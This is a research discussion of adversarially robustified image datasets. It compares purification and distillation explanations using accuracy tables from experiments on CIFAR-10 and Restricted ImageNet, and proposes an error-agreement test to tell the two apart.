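Springer and colleagues offer the most direct measurements of what robustified images contain. They distinguish fragile patterns entangled with visible features, such as the texture of a dog's nose, from fragile patterns that are dataset artefacts unrelated to anything visible. The distinction matters for purification because a filter could remove an artefact cleanly, but removing the nose texture would damage the image of the dog.

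The CIFAR-10 test images were rebuilt using ResNet-50 source models of different robustness, and four other ResNet-50 classifiers were tested on the rebuilt images. Two of these classifiers had been trained on relabelled images and so relied on fragile patterns. All of the networks started from random weights. The columns give the $\varepsilon$ used to adversarially train the source model, with 0 for standard training.

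| Classifier under test | Original images | Source ε = 0 | ε = 1/16 | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 1/2 | 86.5% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| Fragile patterns, random labels | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Fragile patterns, shifted labels | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

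Both lower rows stay above the 10% that guessing would give, so some useful fragile patterns remain with every source.

Springer and colleagues report that these scores fall as the source becomes more robust. The scores do fall from $\varepsilon=0$ to 1/16, but the random-label row then stays nearly flat while the source's training radius grows sixteenfold, so a more robust source doesn't remove the remaining signal. On the reduced-size version of Restricted ImageNet, the corresponding score rises from 24.3% at 1/16 to 31.4% at 1.

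Entanglement explains this well. A weakly robust source already discards the artefacts, and the remaining fragile patterns are parts of larger shapes that any recognisable image must contain. Leaked robust features could also raise the random-label scores, which would explain why those scores rise on more robust images. In the shifted-label row, which controls for leakage, scores for robust sources are 1 to 4 points above chance on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 13 points above chance on the larger photographs.

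"Purified" overstates what the procedure achieves. Springer and colleagues also suggest why entangled patterns could matter when a new network trains on these images. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and once a few highly predictive features have lowered the loss, the gradients for learning other features shrink. If a fragile fragment is easier to learn than the shape that contains it, standard training may make the network rely on the fragment. The network could then be fragile even though every image shows the shape clearly.

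### Marks that only the source recognises

The upper rows of the table are relevant to distillation. A source model correctly classifies its own rebuilt images, but the standard classifier scored only 58.3% on images produced by another standard network, compared with 94.1% on the originals. The two networks had the same architecture and training data, so much of what the source network put into those images was specific to it. The visible content of the starting photographs could also have led the classifier to wrong answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

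When the source is slightly robust ($\varepsilon=1/16$), the standard classifier's score rises to 79.9%. Springer and colleagues infer that robust features are more *universal*, meaning that separately trained networks tend to share them. This fits their attack experiments, in which adversarial examples from slightly robust networks fooled networks with other architectures more often than examples from standard networks did. The gain was small for attacks aimed at any wrong answer and large for attacks aimed at one chosen class, which hardly worked with examples from a standard network.

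This is evidence for the purification account's description of the gradients. A robustified image is mostly a sum of gradients from a robust network, and those gradients point along patterns that other networks also use.

The images still carry traces of the individual source. The second row of the table drops from 86.5% to about 70% when the source's $\varepsilon$ changes from 1/2 to 1/4 or 1. An $\varepsilon=1$ network is less accurate, so part of its 16.5-point gap is expected. The gap for the $\varepsilon=1/4$ source is harder to explain that way. It may come from patterns that withstand changes of 1/4 but not 1/2, which the more robust network would ignore. A cleaner test would compare how two sources with the same $\varepsilon$ but different starting weights score on images made from each other, so that any gap would come from the individual model rather than its level of robustness.

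### Does a better source make better images?

If the images inherit the source's abilities, a better source should give a better dataset. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* contains a small test of this. Its method, BiaMAT, performs adversarial training on two image collections. Images in the second collection that the network confidently assigns to a CIFAR-10 class keep their own labels and go through a separate output layer. The rest get a label spread equally across all CIFAR-10 classes, which teaches the network that the fragile patterns in them do not predict any class.

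The table gives the mean and spread over five runs for new networks trained on robustified images from an ordinary source and from a BiaMAT source.

| Source of the robustified set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a single-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.49% ± 0.20 | 30.79% ± 1.16 |
| BiaMAT | 88.19% ± 0.16 | 31.82% ± 1.06 |

Clean accuracy improves slightly but clearly, by about six standard errors. Robustness improves by 1.03 points, but this is only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

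The attack is a bigger problem, because a single gradient step is one of the weakest tests available. If the attack used the paper's usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the 31% is probably far too high. The 2026 reproduction in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found 2.0% at that radius with 100 steps of PGD. That study used a ResNet-50 and this one a wider network, but that difference probably doesn't explain a gap of 29 points.

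The source networks also differed little in robustness, so the new networks had little difference to inherit. Under AutoAttack, the ordinary source network scored 48.53%, and the BiaMAT networks scored between 48.61% and 50.78%, depending on the second image collection. A gain of about one point in the new networks would be roughly proportionate to that difference, and the experiment is too small to detect it reliably.

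The researchers interpret the result as a sign that BiaMAT networks learn better robust features. Someone who favors the distillation explanation would say that a better teacher produces a better student. Both explanations predict the same outcome, so even a large and certain improvement would not have decided between them.

### How little of the source survives

Strong distillation should produce a new network that works like its source, but the evidence doesn't fit this well. At a radius of 0.5, the 2019 network had less than a third of its source's robust accuracy. In the 2026 study, the images from the second round of rebuilding looked like their starting photographs rather than their targets, which also suggests that the new network had not taken over the source's representation.

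This leaves a modest version of distillation, in which the images pass on some of the source's preferences among features but not its resistance to small changes around each image. A modest version of purification, in which the images make many fragile patterns useless and the network finds others, is nearly the same. The clearest way to distinguish them is to look at the new network's mistakes. If it has learned a particular source's function, its errors on ordinary test images should agree with that source's errors more often than with those of an equally accurate robust network trained from different random weights. If it has only learned from cleaner data, the two rates of agreement should be about equal. The published robustified images and a few adversarially trained networks would be enough for this comparison.
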